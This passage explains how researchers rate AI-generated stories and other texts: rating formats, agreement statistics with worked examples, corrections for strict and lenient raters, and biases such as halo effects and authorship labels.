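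Raters can also mark strong passages, such as an image they liked or the moment when they began to care about a character. These marks can show a developer which parts of a story affected readers. The number of marks is a poor measure of quality, because some raters highlight freely and others hardly at all, so counts reflect differences in severity just as scores do. A count also gives every mark equal weight, although one superb ending may matter more than ten good similes.

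### Choosing a format

The best format depends on what the researchers want to find out, and many studies will need two. For example, a team could ask raters which of two stories is better and then whether they would be happy to have read either one.

| Question | Suitable format | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two systems do readers prefer? | Pairwise comparison with a tie option | Whether either system writes well |
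| How do many sentences or short texts rank on one criterion? | Best-worst scaling in sets of four | How good the top text is |
| How do several systems compare on the same prompt? | Scores for all the texts side by side, as in RankME | Whether the best one is good enough |
| Is a system good enough to use? | Single scores with every point described, or yes-or-no questions | Small differences between good texts |
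| What goes wrong, and how often? | Marked faults, with their type and seriousness | Whether a text without faults is worth reading |
| Which parts of a story affect readers? | Marked strong passages, with reasons | Whether the story works as a whole |
| Which story is more original? | Pairwise comparison by raters who know the genre | Which part of the story makes it original |

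## Measuring agreement and correcting for strict and lenient raters

Whatever format they choose, researchers need to know how much their results would change with other raters. Measured agreement depends on the raters, the choice of statistic and how much the texts differ in quality, but most researchers report a single figure, often Krippendorff's alpha, and treat it as a measure of the raters alone. A study can compare systems very precisely and still have a low agreement figure.

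### What each statistic measures

Suppose Ana, Ben and a third rater, Cleo, score five stories for coherence:

| Story | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| H | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| J | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| K | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| L | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Ben ranks the stories in the same order as Ana but is one point stricter on each. Cleo gives three stories the same score as Ana and differs from her by two points on the other two.

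Percentage agreement is the share of texts to which two raters give the same score. It is 0% for Ana and Ben and 60% for Ana and Cleo. It treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference, and it includes matches that would happen by chance.

Weighted kappa deals with both problems. It compares the differences between two raters with the differences we would expect if someone shuffled each rater's scores among the texts. The usual version squares the differences, so two points count four times as much as one:

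weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference on the same text) / (average squared difference after shuffling)

Ana and Ben differ by one point on every story, so their average squared difference is 1. Across all 25 ways to pair one of Ana's scores with one of Ben's, the average squared difference is 3.08. Kappa is therefore 1 − 1/3.08, or 0.68.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

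Observed disagreement is again the average squared difference between scores for the same text, which is 1 for Ana and Ben. To get the expected disagreement, we pool all ten scores, ignoring who gave them and to which story. The pool contains 45 pairs, whose squared differences add up to 129, an average of 2.87. Alpha is 1 − 1/2.87, or 0.65. For Ana and Cleo, the observed disagreement is 1.6 and the expected disagreement is 2.31, so alpha is 0.31.

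Other versions of alpha measure the distance between scores differently, such as the version for unordered labels. According to the guide *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), the statistic works with any number of raters and with missing scores. This makes it convenient for crowdsourced studies, where each worker reads only some of the texts.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics, lists six versions. They differ mainly in whether a rater's severity counts as error and whether the figure is for one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. Ana and Ben's single-rater intraclass correlation is 0.72 if severity counts as error (absolute agreement) and 1.00 if it doesn't (consistency).

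| Statistic | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cleo | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0% | 60% | How often do two raters give the same score? |
| Weighted kappa | 0.68 | 0.23 | How much closer are two raters than if their scores were shuffled? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.65 | 0.31 | How much closer are scores for the same text than scores from the whole pool? |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 | 0.27 | How much of the variation comes from the texts if severity counts as error? |
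| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.23 | How much comes from the texts if severity doesn't count? |

Cleo matches Ana better by percentage agreement, but Ben matches her better by every other statistic. The last two rows also show why each pair disagrees. Ben's figure rises to 1.00 when severity is ignored, so severity explains all of his disagreement with Ana. Cleo's figure stays low, so she and Ana disagree about which stories are coherent.

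Researchers can make the same check by comparing alpha with a correlation, which ignores how strict each rater is. *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for German public administration, made this comparison for three LLM judges. The judges agreed poorly on some measures, with an alpha of 0.42 in the worst case, but their rank correlations were almost the same as their alphas, so differences in strictness were not the main cause of the disagreement.

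The choice of agreement statistic can make the same ratings look mediocre or excellent. For one set of expert ratings of three systems, *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.443 and an intraclass correlation of 0.888, which it calls excellent. The intraclass correlation is higher largely because it ignores differences in how strict the reviewers are and measures the reliability of all the reviewers' average rating, whereas alpha measures agreement between single reviewers.

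Percentage agreement is most misleading when nearly all the scores are the same. Suppose two raters never read the stories, and each gives a 5 to a random 95% of them and a 4 to the rest. They will agree on 90.5% of the stories, but alpha will be about 0. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern in some of its data and recommends reporting both percentage agreement and a chance-corrected measure such as alpha.

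Human ratings show a milder version of the problem. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) analysed 371 news summaries that two people had scored from 1 to 7. For factual accuracy, the two scores were identical 68.5% of the time, yet weighted kappa was only 0.50, because so many summaries got a 7. For content coverage, identical scores were much rarer, but kappa was almost the same, at 0.48.

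James mentions Gwet's AC1 as an alternative that is more stable when scores are lopsided. But AC1 would be about 0.9 for the two raters who never read the stories. You can't tell from any agreement statistic whether raters gave nearly everything a 5 because the stories were good or because the raters weren't reading them.

### The same raters with different texts

For a single rater, reliability has a simple form:

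reliability = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance from raters)

The variance from raters includes taste and momentary error, and also severity if that counts as error. Suppose this variance is 0.5 and the raters score stories that differ widely in quality, with a true variance of 1.3. The standard deviation of true quality is then 1.14 points, so the stories cover most of a five-point scale. Reliability is 1.3/(1.3 + 0.5), or 0.72.

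Now suppose the same raters, working just as carefully, score stories by two strong models. The quality of these stories has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, or a variance of 0.04. Reliability falls to 0.04/0.54, or 0.07.

These results are close to the alphas of 0.72 and 0.070 in the two UCLA story studies. A narrower range of stories could therefore lower alpha that much without any change in the raters, although the example doesn't show that this happened.

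For example, one team analysed 83 reviews of 25 grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded, and estimated the reliability as exactly zero. Funded proposals are among the best, so they probably differ less in quality than proposals in general. A later article nonetheless cited the estimate as support for the view that peer review is completely arbitrary.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined reviews of both good and bad proposals, using 2,076 NIH applications and 72 applications to another programme. Reliability was above 0.6 in both sets, but estimates of zero became likely when they kept only the top proposals. They also found that the usual method can return zero when the true reliability is higher, because each proposal has only about three reviews.

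Erosheva and colleagues advise against estimating reliability from such a narrow range. This is good advice for anyone who wants to know whether reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones. But a funder choosing among the best 25 needs to know that the reviews barely separate them. Similarly, a researcher comparing stories by two strong models needs to know if the ratings barely separate the stories.

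A team can answer both questions by adding a small set of stories that obviously differ in quality. The UCLA researchers could have used their old stories for this. The team should calculate alpha separately for this set, because pooling it with the main set would raise alpha without making the main comparison more precise.

### How many raters each text needs

Averaging several raters reduces the error but leaves the differences between texts as they were. If the variance between texts is V and the error variance of one rater is E, the average of k independent raters has an error variance of E/k. Its reliability is therefore

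V / (V + E/k)

One rater's reliability, r, is V/(V + E). Writing this in terms of r gives the formula used earlier to work back from 12 students to one, known as the Spearman-Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, a rater's error variance is four times the variance between texts. Averaging three raters' scores reduces it to 4/3 of the variance between texts, so reliability is 1/(1 + 4/3), or 0.43. With 16 raters it falls to 1/4, and reliability is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.80.

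| Raters per text | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 0.80 |
| 36 | 0.90 |

Each extra rater increases reliability by less than the one before. The first 16 raters brought it to 0.80, but reaching 0.90 takes 20 more.

To find the number of raters for a target reliability R, we can turn the formula round:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Reaching a target of 0.80 would take 13 raters per story at the single-rater figure of 0.24 from the 2024 UCLA ratings, and 46 at the figure of 0.08 from the 2026 comparisons. A pilot with few texts gives only a rough estimate of r, and when r is low, a small error in it greatly changes the number of raters needed.

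In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) tested the formula by repeating an older study twice. In each repeat, crowd workers rated how similar the two words were in each of 353 pairs, with 13 ratings per pair. Alpha was 0.574 between single ratings from the two repeats and 0.940 between the averages of 13. They also drew two ratings per pair from one repeat and used the formula to predict the reliability of larger groups. The predictions were close to the observed values.

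Wong and Paritosh point out that many papers publish average ratings but report only the reliability of individual ratings, which makes the data look less reliable than they are. They recommend reporting both the reliability of individual ratings, which shows how well people agree on the task, and the reliability of the averages, which shows how stable the published averages are.

The formula assumes that additional raters will be like the current ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applied it to five LLM judges from different companies and treated the result as an upper bound, because these judges weren't interchangeable. A panel that starts with English students and adds crowd workers would also violate this assumption.

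A reliable average can also be a poor predictor of any one reader's score. If single-rater reliability is 0.2, the averages of two groups of 16 students will match well, but two students will still often disagree. Averaging also can't remove an error that all the raters share. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, one or two repeated scorings of an essay were enough to give an LLM judge's average a reliability of 0.80 or more. Yet on three of four sets of English essays, a trained rater's scores were closer to a second trained rater's than to the LLM judges'.

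### Reliable scores and reliable comparisons

Sixteen raters per story would be too expensive for most studies. But many researchers only want to know which system writes better, so they don't need a dependable score for each story. For that comparison, it is usually better to spend the money on more prompts than on more raters per story.

Suppose two systems write one story each for every prompt. Within each system, the true quality of the stories has a variance of 0.25, and a single rating has an error variance of 1, so single-rater reliability is again 0.2. If the errors are independent and there are n prompts with k raters per story, the difference between the systems' averages has a standard error of

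√(2(0.25 + 1/k) / n)

The factor of 2 is there because both averages contain error. The table shows three ways to spend 240 ratings on each system.

| Prompts | Raters per story | Reliability of a story's score | 95% margin for the difference between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.80 | ±0.40 |
| 80 | 3 | 0.43 | ±0.24 |
| 240 | 1 | 0.20 | ±0.20 |

The design with the most reliable story scores gives the least precise comparison between systems. Extra ratings of the same 15 stories don't show how the systems would do on other prompts, and one system may have scored higher on those 15 by chance.

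If each story gets only one rating, researchers can't calculate agreement or tell whether an unusual score is due to the story or the rater. Having several people rate a random subset of the stories solves this with little extra work.

Adding prompts doesn't cancel out a rater's taste for a system's style. Someone who loves spare prose will, on every prompt, favour the system that writes it. Suppose people's preferences for one system over the other vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With three raters in the study, this variation alone gives the difference between systems a margin of error of about ±0.57 points, even with a thousand prompts. With 25 raters, the margin is ±0.20. A study meant to represent readers in general therefore needs many different raters, although each story may need only one or two of them.

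### Cut-offs and the case for correlation

Many researchers compare alpha with a fixed standard. In his 1980 textbook on content analysis, Krippendorff recommends discarding data below 0.67, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8, and relying on data above that. Landis and Koch, whose scale is also common, call anything from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial". Ana and Ben's alpha of 0.65 would therefore count as substantial on Landis and Koch's scale, even though Krippendorff recommends discarding data with an alpha that low.

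*Agreement is overrated* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) reviewed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 in which people evaluated generated text. Only 24 reported agreement, and nine of these used a statistic that didn't suit their data. The five papers that used Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.62, and applying his standard for acceptable agreement would have meant discarding most of the field's evaluations.

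No single reliability cut-off suits every use of the ratings. The 240-prompt design in the last table would fail with a reliability of 0.20, although it gives the most precise comparison. A cut-off makes more sense when each story's score matters, for example when researchers use the scores to check an LLM judge story by story. They should then apply it to the reliability of the average score, since that is the score they use. With three raters in the same example, a story's average still has a margin of ±1.1 points.

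Amidei and colleagues propose reporting a correlation alongside agreement. They argue that raters shouldn't be expected to give identical scores, because people can reasonably differ about how fluent or useful a text is. It matters more that the raters are consistent relative to one another, as Ana and Ben are.

Amidei and colleagues' best example is a set of 5,822 image descriptions that three experts scored from 1 to 4. Kappa was 0.52, which fails Krippendorff's test, but the correlation was 0.98. When the experts disagreed, the second systematically gave higher scores than the first, and the third higher than the second. Amidei and colleagues conclude that the correlation suggests the ratings are reliable.

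Amidei and colleagues' choice of statistics exaggerates the contrast between kappa and correlation. They used unweighted kappa, which counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement. They measured correlation with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out every pair of texts that either rater scored equally, a large share of the pairs on a four-point scale. They acknowledge that gamma tends to be higher than other correlations.

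On a yes-or-no scale, gamma can be almost meaningless. Suppose one rater calls nine of ten sentences fluent, and another calls only one of those nine fluent. They agree on just two of the ten sentences, but gamma is 1, the maximum, because the second rater never accepts a sentence that the first rejects. In one pilot study with ten questions and a yes-or-no scale for fluency, three native speakers reached a gamma of 1 but a kappa below 0.4, so the high gamma is weak evidence that they understood fluency the same way.

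Krippendorff's objection to correlation applies more widely. A correlation shows whether we can predict one rater's scores from another's, but reliability requires the scores to be the same. He is right when differences in rater severity can affect the conclusion. When they can't, as in a ranking of systems that every rater has scored, Amidei and colleagues have the better argument. However, the consistency version of the intraclass correlation would suit their purpose better than gamma, because gamma leaves out tied pairs.

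Another standard for an LLM judge is whether it agrees with people as well as they agree with one another. Meeting this standard can mislead researchers into concluding that the judge can replace people, as *Beyond Correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows. On a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, alpha was 0.70 between people and 0.72 between the people's majority answer and the answer from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model now long obsolete. On the 58% of questions where all the people agreed, alpha between their answer and the model's was only 0.83.

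People's alpha on those questions was 1.00, but only because the researchers had selected questions on which people agreed. A fairer objection to the overall figures is that they compare single people with majority answers. A majority is more reliable than its individual members, just as an average is more reliable than a single rating, so the judge had the easier test.

### When a strict rater reads more of one system's texts

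Suppose two systems write equally well and each produces 40 stories. One rater is 0.8 points stricter than the other and happens to read 75% of system A's stories but only 25% of system B's.

| Rater | A's stories | Average | B's stories | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30 | 3.0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Lenient | 10 | 3.8 | 30 | 3.8 |
| Both | 40 | 3.2 | 40 | 3.6 |

B appears to be 0.4 points better. This false difference is the gap in severity between the raters (0.8 points) multiplied by the difference in the strict rater's share of the two systems' stories (0.75 − 0.25). With 4,000 stories per system, the false difference would still be 0.4, but its confidence interval would be much narrower. Such an uneven split of ratings can easily happen on a crowdsourcing site if researchers post the systems' stories at different times and workers choose how many to rate.

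The simplest remedy is to give each rater the same share of every system's stories, for example by assigning all the stories for a prompt, one from each system, in random order. But raters drop out or skip stories, so the final data may be less balanced than planned.

Balance also protects only the comparison, so strict or lenient raters can still shift the score of each story and the overall level. To correct the level, researchers need texts with established scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* estimates that 30 to 100 such essays would remove most of the correctable error in an LLM judge's scores. In the worst case, the correction reduced the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. It removed the judges' overall severity but not their disagreements about particular essays. Correcting scores for stories is harder because somebody has to decide what the established scores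 should be.

### Mixed models

If the assignment was uneven, researchers can correct the results afterwards with a mixed model. In its basic form,

score = system's average + effect of the prompt − severity of the rater + remaining error

A computer estimates all the parts together. In the table above, the strict rater gave both systems 3.0 and the lenient rater gave both 3.8. The model therefore attributes the gap in the systems' overall averages to the raters and gives the two systems equal estimates.

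The model is "mixed" because it treats the systems as the particular ones the researchers want to compare, and the raters and prompts as samples from larger groups. It therefore moves its estimate of a rater's severity towards the average if that rater scored only a few stories, since a few low scores may just mean that those stories were bad.

Researchers can add a term to the model for how much each rater favors each system. This usually widens the interval around the estimated difference between the systems, as it should, because the interval then accounts for the possibility that other raters would have preferred the other system. With only three raters, the model can't estimate well how much these preferences vary between raters.

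No model can correct for the difference between raters if the strict rater reads only A's stories and the lenient rater reads only B's. The averages would be 3.0 and 3.8, which could mean that A is worse or that its rater is stricter. Raters need to score some of the same texts or be linked by a chain of other raters, each of whom shares texts with the next. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five raters per text, with overlap across the whole set.

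### The many-facet Rasch model

Language testers usually correct for severity with the many-facet Rasch model, which also drops the assumption that all steps on the scale are the same size. It describes how likely a rater is to choose one score over the score just below it. As Sachdeva and Boudol write it,

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

Here P(k) is the probability of score k, θ is the quality of the text, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, α is the severity of the rater, and τ(k) is the threshold for moving up to score k. The model includes δ because a high score may be harder to get for surprise than for grammar. The α here is unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha.

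Suppose a story has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0, and the threshold between a 3 and a 4 is 0.5. For a rater of average severity (0), the right-hand side is 0.5. The odds of a 4 over a 3 are then e to the power 0.5, or 1.65 to 1, so among the cases where the rater gives a 3 or a 4, 62% are 4s. For a rater with a severity of 1, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the share of 4s falls to 38%. Fitting the model to many such ratings gives an estimate of each text's quality, adjusted for the severity of its raters.

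*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that, under this model, a strict rater and a lenient rater should give different scores. Low agreement is then a problem only to the extent that differences in severity can't explain it.

The adjustment depends on strong assumptions. According to Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, the standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that a rater's severity doesn't vary with the text or the order of the work. The Mechanical Turk workers who became more lenient when they read only GPT-2's stories would violate the assumption of constant severity. Mignemi and colleagues offer a version in which a rater's consistency can change during the work and a score can depend on the previous text. But the extra terms require more data,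 and studies of story ratings often have little.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern about the family of models that includes this one. Statisticians developed the standard methods for human test data, but AI benchmark data often look quite different.

Even a model that fits reasonably well leaves a lot of disagreement unexplained. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the standard model to the scores that eight people gave 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The estimates of quality had a reliability of 0.859, but each estimate pooled 32 scores. The model's typical error in predicting a single score was still 0.89 points on a five-point scale, after allowing for the summary, the rater and the criterion. Much of what remains is taste and momentary error,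 which correcting for severity doesn't remove.

### Whether correction changes the ranking

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied a Rasch model to ratings that OpenAI collected for a 2020 study of summarisation. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of 639 news articles on four criteria, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources: 17 versions of language models, human writers, and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. Some summaries had scores from two raters, but many had scores from only one.

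Their version of the model gives each rater separate thresholds, so it can also detect a rater who keeps to the middle of the scale. Such a rater's thresholds for very low and very high scores are far apart. One of the 15 raters, Rater 10, was both strict and unusually inclined to give middle scores.

By average score, the best language model was T5, followed by a model trained on human-written summaries of such articles and then one trained on human feedback. After the correction, the model trained on human feedback and a smaller one trained in a similar way moved ahead of all the other models and the human writers, and T5 came next. The models without training in summarisation stayed near the bottom. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change to raters' severity and how they used the scale, since strict raters, including Rater 10, had scored the model that ranked first after the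 correction.

However, there is good reason to doubt that severity explains the new order, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. Strict raters should therefore have lowered all the averages by about the same amount, much as in a balanced design. The change may come instead from the adjustment for raters who avoid the ends of the scale, or from the model's conversion of scores, which can stretch differences near the top, where many summaries had a 7.

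The researchers also fitted the model separately for each source, because they couldn't estimate a joint model that included source as a term. Each separate fit measures a rater's severity relative to the other raters of the same source, so it wouldn't show whether all of them were strict. The separate fits also don't automatically share a zero point, so it is unclear how far their quality estimates can be compared. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the results as a proof of concept, and the corrected ranking has no margins of error.

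A pre-registered test found that correcting for severity had much less effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* ranked 12 LLM judges by how well they agreed with human essay scores, before and after the correction. The largest reversal between two judges was 0.029 on the agreement scale, while chance alone could have produced 0.107. The test ranked judges, not writing systems, but every judge had scored every essay in a set, and correction changes little in such a design.

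A simpler check for the summaries would be to compare each pair of sources using only the articles where the same rater scored both summaries. The rater's severity cancels out in each comparison, so no statistical model is needed to correct for it. If the models trained on human feedback still scored higher than T5, the corrected ranking would be much easier to believe.

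## Whether agreed ratings capture a quality that is hard to define

Correcting for raters' severity can't show what they were judging. A panel that scores stories for creativity may agree closely because its members all recognise creativity, or because they all respond to good grammar. Some researchers therefore break a hard-to-define quality into parts that are easier to judge, while others leave it undefined and trust experts to recognise it.

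### Fourteen tests for a short story

Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Art or Artifice?*, divided creativity in fiction into 14 yes-or-no tests. They took four headings (fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration) from the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking, which measures people's creativity through tasks such as finding unusual uses for objects. Eight people who write, study or teach creative writing proposed 126 measures under these headings, and the researchers merged the measures into the 14 tests. One test is whether the ending feels "natural and earned", and another is whether the story works on more than one level of meaning.

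Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers with MFAs, then applied the tests to 48 stories. Twelve had appeared in *The New Yorker*. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, all long obsolete, each wrote 12 more of similar length from one-sentence summaries of those stories' plots. Three experts judged each story without knowing its author and gave a reason for every answer. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, Claude's 30.0%, GPT-4's 27.9% and GPT-3.5's 8.7%.

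Kappa for single tests ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 and averaged 0.41. The number of tests a story passed had a correlation of 0.69 between experts. Chakrabarty and colleagues take these figures as support for the tests, but the large gap between the magazine's stories and the models' could have produced most of the agreement on single tests. Suppose the experts had answered at random, but with each source's actual pass rate. Kappa would then be about

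variance of the four pass rates / (average pass rate × average fail rate)

For the test about levels of meaning, the pass rates by source were 88.9%, 11.1%, 5.6% and 2.8%. Their average is 0.271 and their variance is 0.128, so if the experts agreed only about differences between sources, kappa would be 0.128/(0.271 × 0.729), or 0.65. The actual figure was 0.66. The same calculation for all 14 tests gives an average of 0.40, compared with the 0.41 that the experts reached. The experts clearly agreed that the magazine's stories were better, but most tests show little sign that they agreed about which stories from the same source were better. The clearest exception is originality of theme, where kappa was 0.66 and differences between sources alone would give only 0.43.

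The main objection to defining a quality in parts is that the list of parts may be wrong. Five of the 14 tests come under fluency and cover things like pacing and coherence, so a competent but unoriginal story can pass them. The total also gives an earned ending the same weight as an original theme. And the list may favour one kind of fiction, because the eight experts refined their measures while reading a story from *The New Yorker*, which also supplied the human stories for the comparison. Writers of thrillers or folk tales might have proposed different tests. But the tests are public, so critics can drop the ones they reject and recalculate the total.

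### Experts without a definition

The psychologist Teresa Amabile took the opposite approach with the Consensual Assessment Technique, which she published in 1982. *Consensual Assessment* (Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller, 2011) gives the working definition that a product is creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree it is. The judges must know the field well enough to have formed their own standards. Researchers give them no criteria or training, which avoids teaching them the researchers' taste.

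The judges work alone and see the products in different random orders. They rate the products relative to one another, because most would score very low beside the greatest works in the field. When a task is new, the judges also rate technical quality and, where it applies, aesthetic appeal, so that researchers can check whether the creativity scores measure anything separate from those qualities.

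Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, had 13 writers, editors, teachers and psychologists rate the creativity of writing by American eighth graders, who are about 13 years old. The judges sorted each kind of writing into three piles and then into six levels. The researchers quote an earlier study's instructions as an example of the method: "What creativity means to you can remain a mystery."

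| Writing | Reliability of the 13-judge average | Average correlation in three pairs of judges | One judge, worked back from the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 stories | 0.940 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| 103 personal narratives | 0.957 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 102 poems | 0.868 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The last two columns should be similar, since both describe single judges. Baer and colleagues offer the pair correlations as the more cautious figures, but these come from only three of the 78 possible pairs of judges for each kind of writing. The figures in the last column, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, use all 13 judges and are lower, especially for poems.

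Baer and colleagues attributed the high reliability to the unusually wide range of creativity in a national sample of students. But the judges scored only creativity, so nobody can tell how much of their agreement reflected writing ability. A student who struggles to write a sentence will probably get a low creativity score from every judge.

Large panels also make agreement between individual judges look higher than it is. *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a critical review of the technique, describes a study in which 106 college students and ten poets rated the creativity of more than 200 poems. Reliability was 0.94 for all the students and 0.83 for the poets, but only 0.53 for ten students. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.10 for one student and 0.33 for one poet.

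Cseh and Jeffries also conclude from earlier work that novices' ratings often don't match experts' well enough to replace them. This is a difficulty for a technique that defines creativity by agreement. If 106 students agree well on average and ten poets do too, but the two groups' scores differ, then by the technique's definition both groups have measured creativity. Baer and colleagues go further and treat high reliability as proof that the ratings are valid, as the UCLA researchers did with psychological depth.

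Supporters can reply that experts decide what counts as creative in most fields. Baer and colleagues argue that if experts in a field can't recognise creativity, no assessment of it there can mean anything. Hennessey and colleagues accept that every judgment of creativity depends on its time and place. The supporters' reply is a good defence of the claim that poets find certain poems creative, but it doesn't support the claim that those poems are creative whoever reads them.

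Researchers also apply the technique less uniformly than its rules suggest. Cseh and Jeffries found studies that used between two and 134 judges, and scales of three to ten points. They know of no study that tested how many works a judge can compare at once, although Baer and colleagues' judges each had 308 to sort.

A team can use both approaches by asking raters for an overall judgment of creativity before they see and answer the separate tests. If the answers to the tests predict the overall judgments poorly, the tests probably leave out something that matters to these raters.

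### Published agreement on hundreds of criteria

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) looked for agreement figures across a much wider range of criteria. Their paper, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, is mainly about whether one language model can convey a criterion to another. They used 1,270 criteria from eight fields, including humour, creative writing and peer review.

In each trial, a model labelled texts by a criterion, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model saw some of the labelled texts and wrote the rule it inferred. The first model then applied that rule to new texts, and the researchers checked how well these labels matched the ones it gave the same texts under the original criterion. They repeated this with 14 models of different sizes and compared the results with those for simple mechanical rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark.

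The models already did as well on 321 criteria, which the researchers call "reaches", as on the mechanical rules. Many of these concern a local feature, such as the setup and punchline of a joke. Another 884, such as whether an invented world is coherent, are "rising", meaning that results were still improving in the most capable models. The other 65 are "bounded", meaning that results levelled off below the standard. Many of these depend on a community or an author's identity, such as a distinctive comic persona.

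These groups describe communication between language models, so they don't show which criteria people agree on. To find that out, Spangher and colleagues searched for published studies of human agreement. They classed agreement as high at 0.80 or above, moderate from 0.40 to 0.79, and low below 0.40.

| Criteria | With a published study | High | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 37 of 65 | 22% (8) | 54% (20) | 24% (9) |
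| Reaches and rising | 679 of 1,205 | 4% | 43% | 53% |

People seem to agree more on the criteria that models struggle to convey (the "bounded" criteria), but the evidence for this is weak. Which criteria count as bounded depends heavily on the test texts, since 92 were bounded with one half of the texts and only 41 with the other. Many of the bounded criteria for humour also describe things that a short Reddit joke can't contain, such as a persona kept up across many pieces. The models conveyed these criteria better when they labelled longer comic writing.

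A language model agent ran three or four web searches for each bounded criterion, but searched for the others by family because there were so many. A second pass checked that each cited paper existed and that the figures appeared in its text. The collection is therefore a useful guide to what researchers have measured. However, a criterion with no study listed may still have been studied, and the percentages don't estimate how often people agree on criteria in general.

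Many of the matches are also loose. The high figure for concrete imagery comes from rating single words for concreteness. Five criteria about rhythm and sound count as high because of the ten poets' figure of 0.83, but the poets were rating creativity, and the figure for one poet would be low. In the other direction, *Art or Artifice?* alone supplies 131 of the 357 low verdicts, and without those criteria the share of low verdicts in the second row falls from 53% to 41%.

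The individual studies are more informative than the totals. Trained coders reached an alpha of 0.82 on whether a television scene contained parody. Agreement was lower when raters had to say how good something was. Three comedians who rated the originality of 240 jokes reached a kappa of only 0.19, and alpha for the funniness of 10,000 short texts was 0.12. Breaking a quality into parts may therefore raise agreement most when each part is something a text either contains or doesn't.

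### Agreeing for the wrong reason

A halo effect can make two raters agree about a criterion that neither has judged. Suppose a story has a superb opening and a plot that contradicts itself. Two readers who liked the opening may both give the story a 5 for coherence.

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people rated 200 stories, half of them written by language models, for creativity and ten related qualities. Their creativity scores correlated with all ten. A general liking for some stories could explain this, because it would raise all the scores together. But the strongest correlations included those with novelty, originality and surprise, which suggests that the raters did distinguish between the qualities to some extent.

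Researchers can look for a halo by having different people score each criterion. If creativity and fluency scores are closely linked when one person gives both, but much less so when two people give one each, the link probably came partly from each person's overall impression. Researchers need to allow for ordinary disagreement between raters, which also weakens the link. This test will miss a halo that all the raters share, such as one caused by a superb opening. Researchers can look for a shared halo by changing one quality and checking whether the scores for the others change. If they correct only the spelling in half the copies of a story and its originality score rises in those copies, raters have been counting spelling as originality.

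Confident style can have a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write answers with different levels of assertiveness. Raters tended to miss factual errors in the more assertive answers.

Beliefs about who wrote a passage can also shift judgments of it. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people saw pairs of passages and chose the one that better matched the named style. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw the two labels swapped. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

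| Labels | People who chose the AI passage | AI models that chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The gap between true and swapped labels was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for AI judges. Either kind of label moved people's choices by about six to eight points compared with no label. Labels can also create agreement. If AI judges chose independently at the rates in the table, two of them would pick the same passage 50% of the time without labels and 58% with true ones, although the passages are identical.

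The human labels named Queneau and his translator, so some of the effect on people may come from the prestige of a famous author. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and found a similar bias, but only in AI models. The participants were judging whether a passage fitted a style, so the effect on judgments of quality could be larger or smaller.

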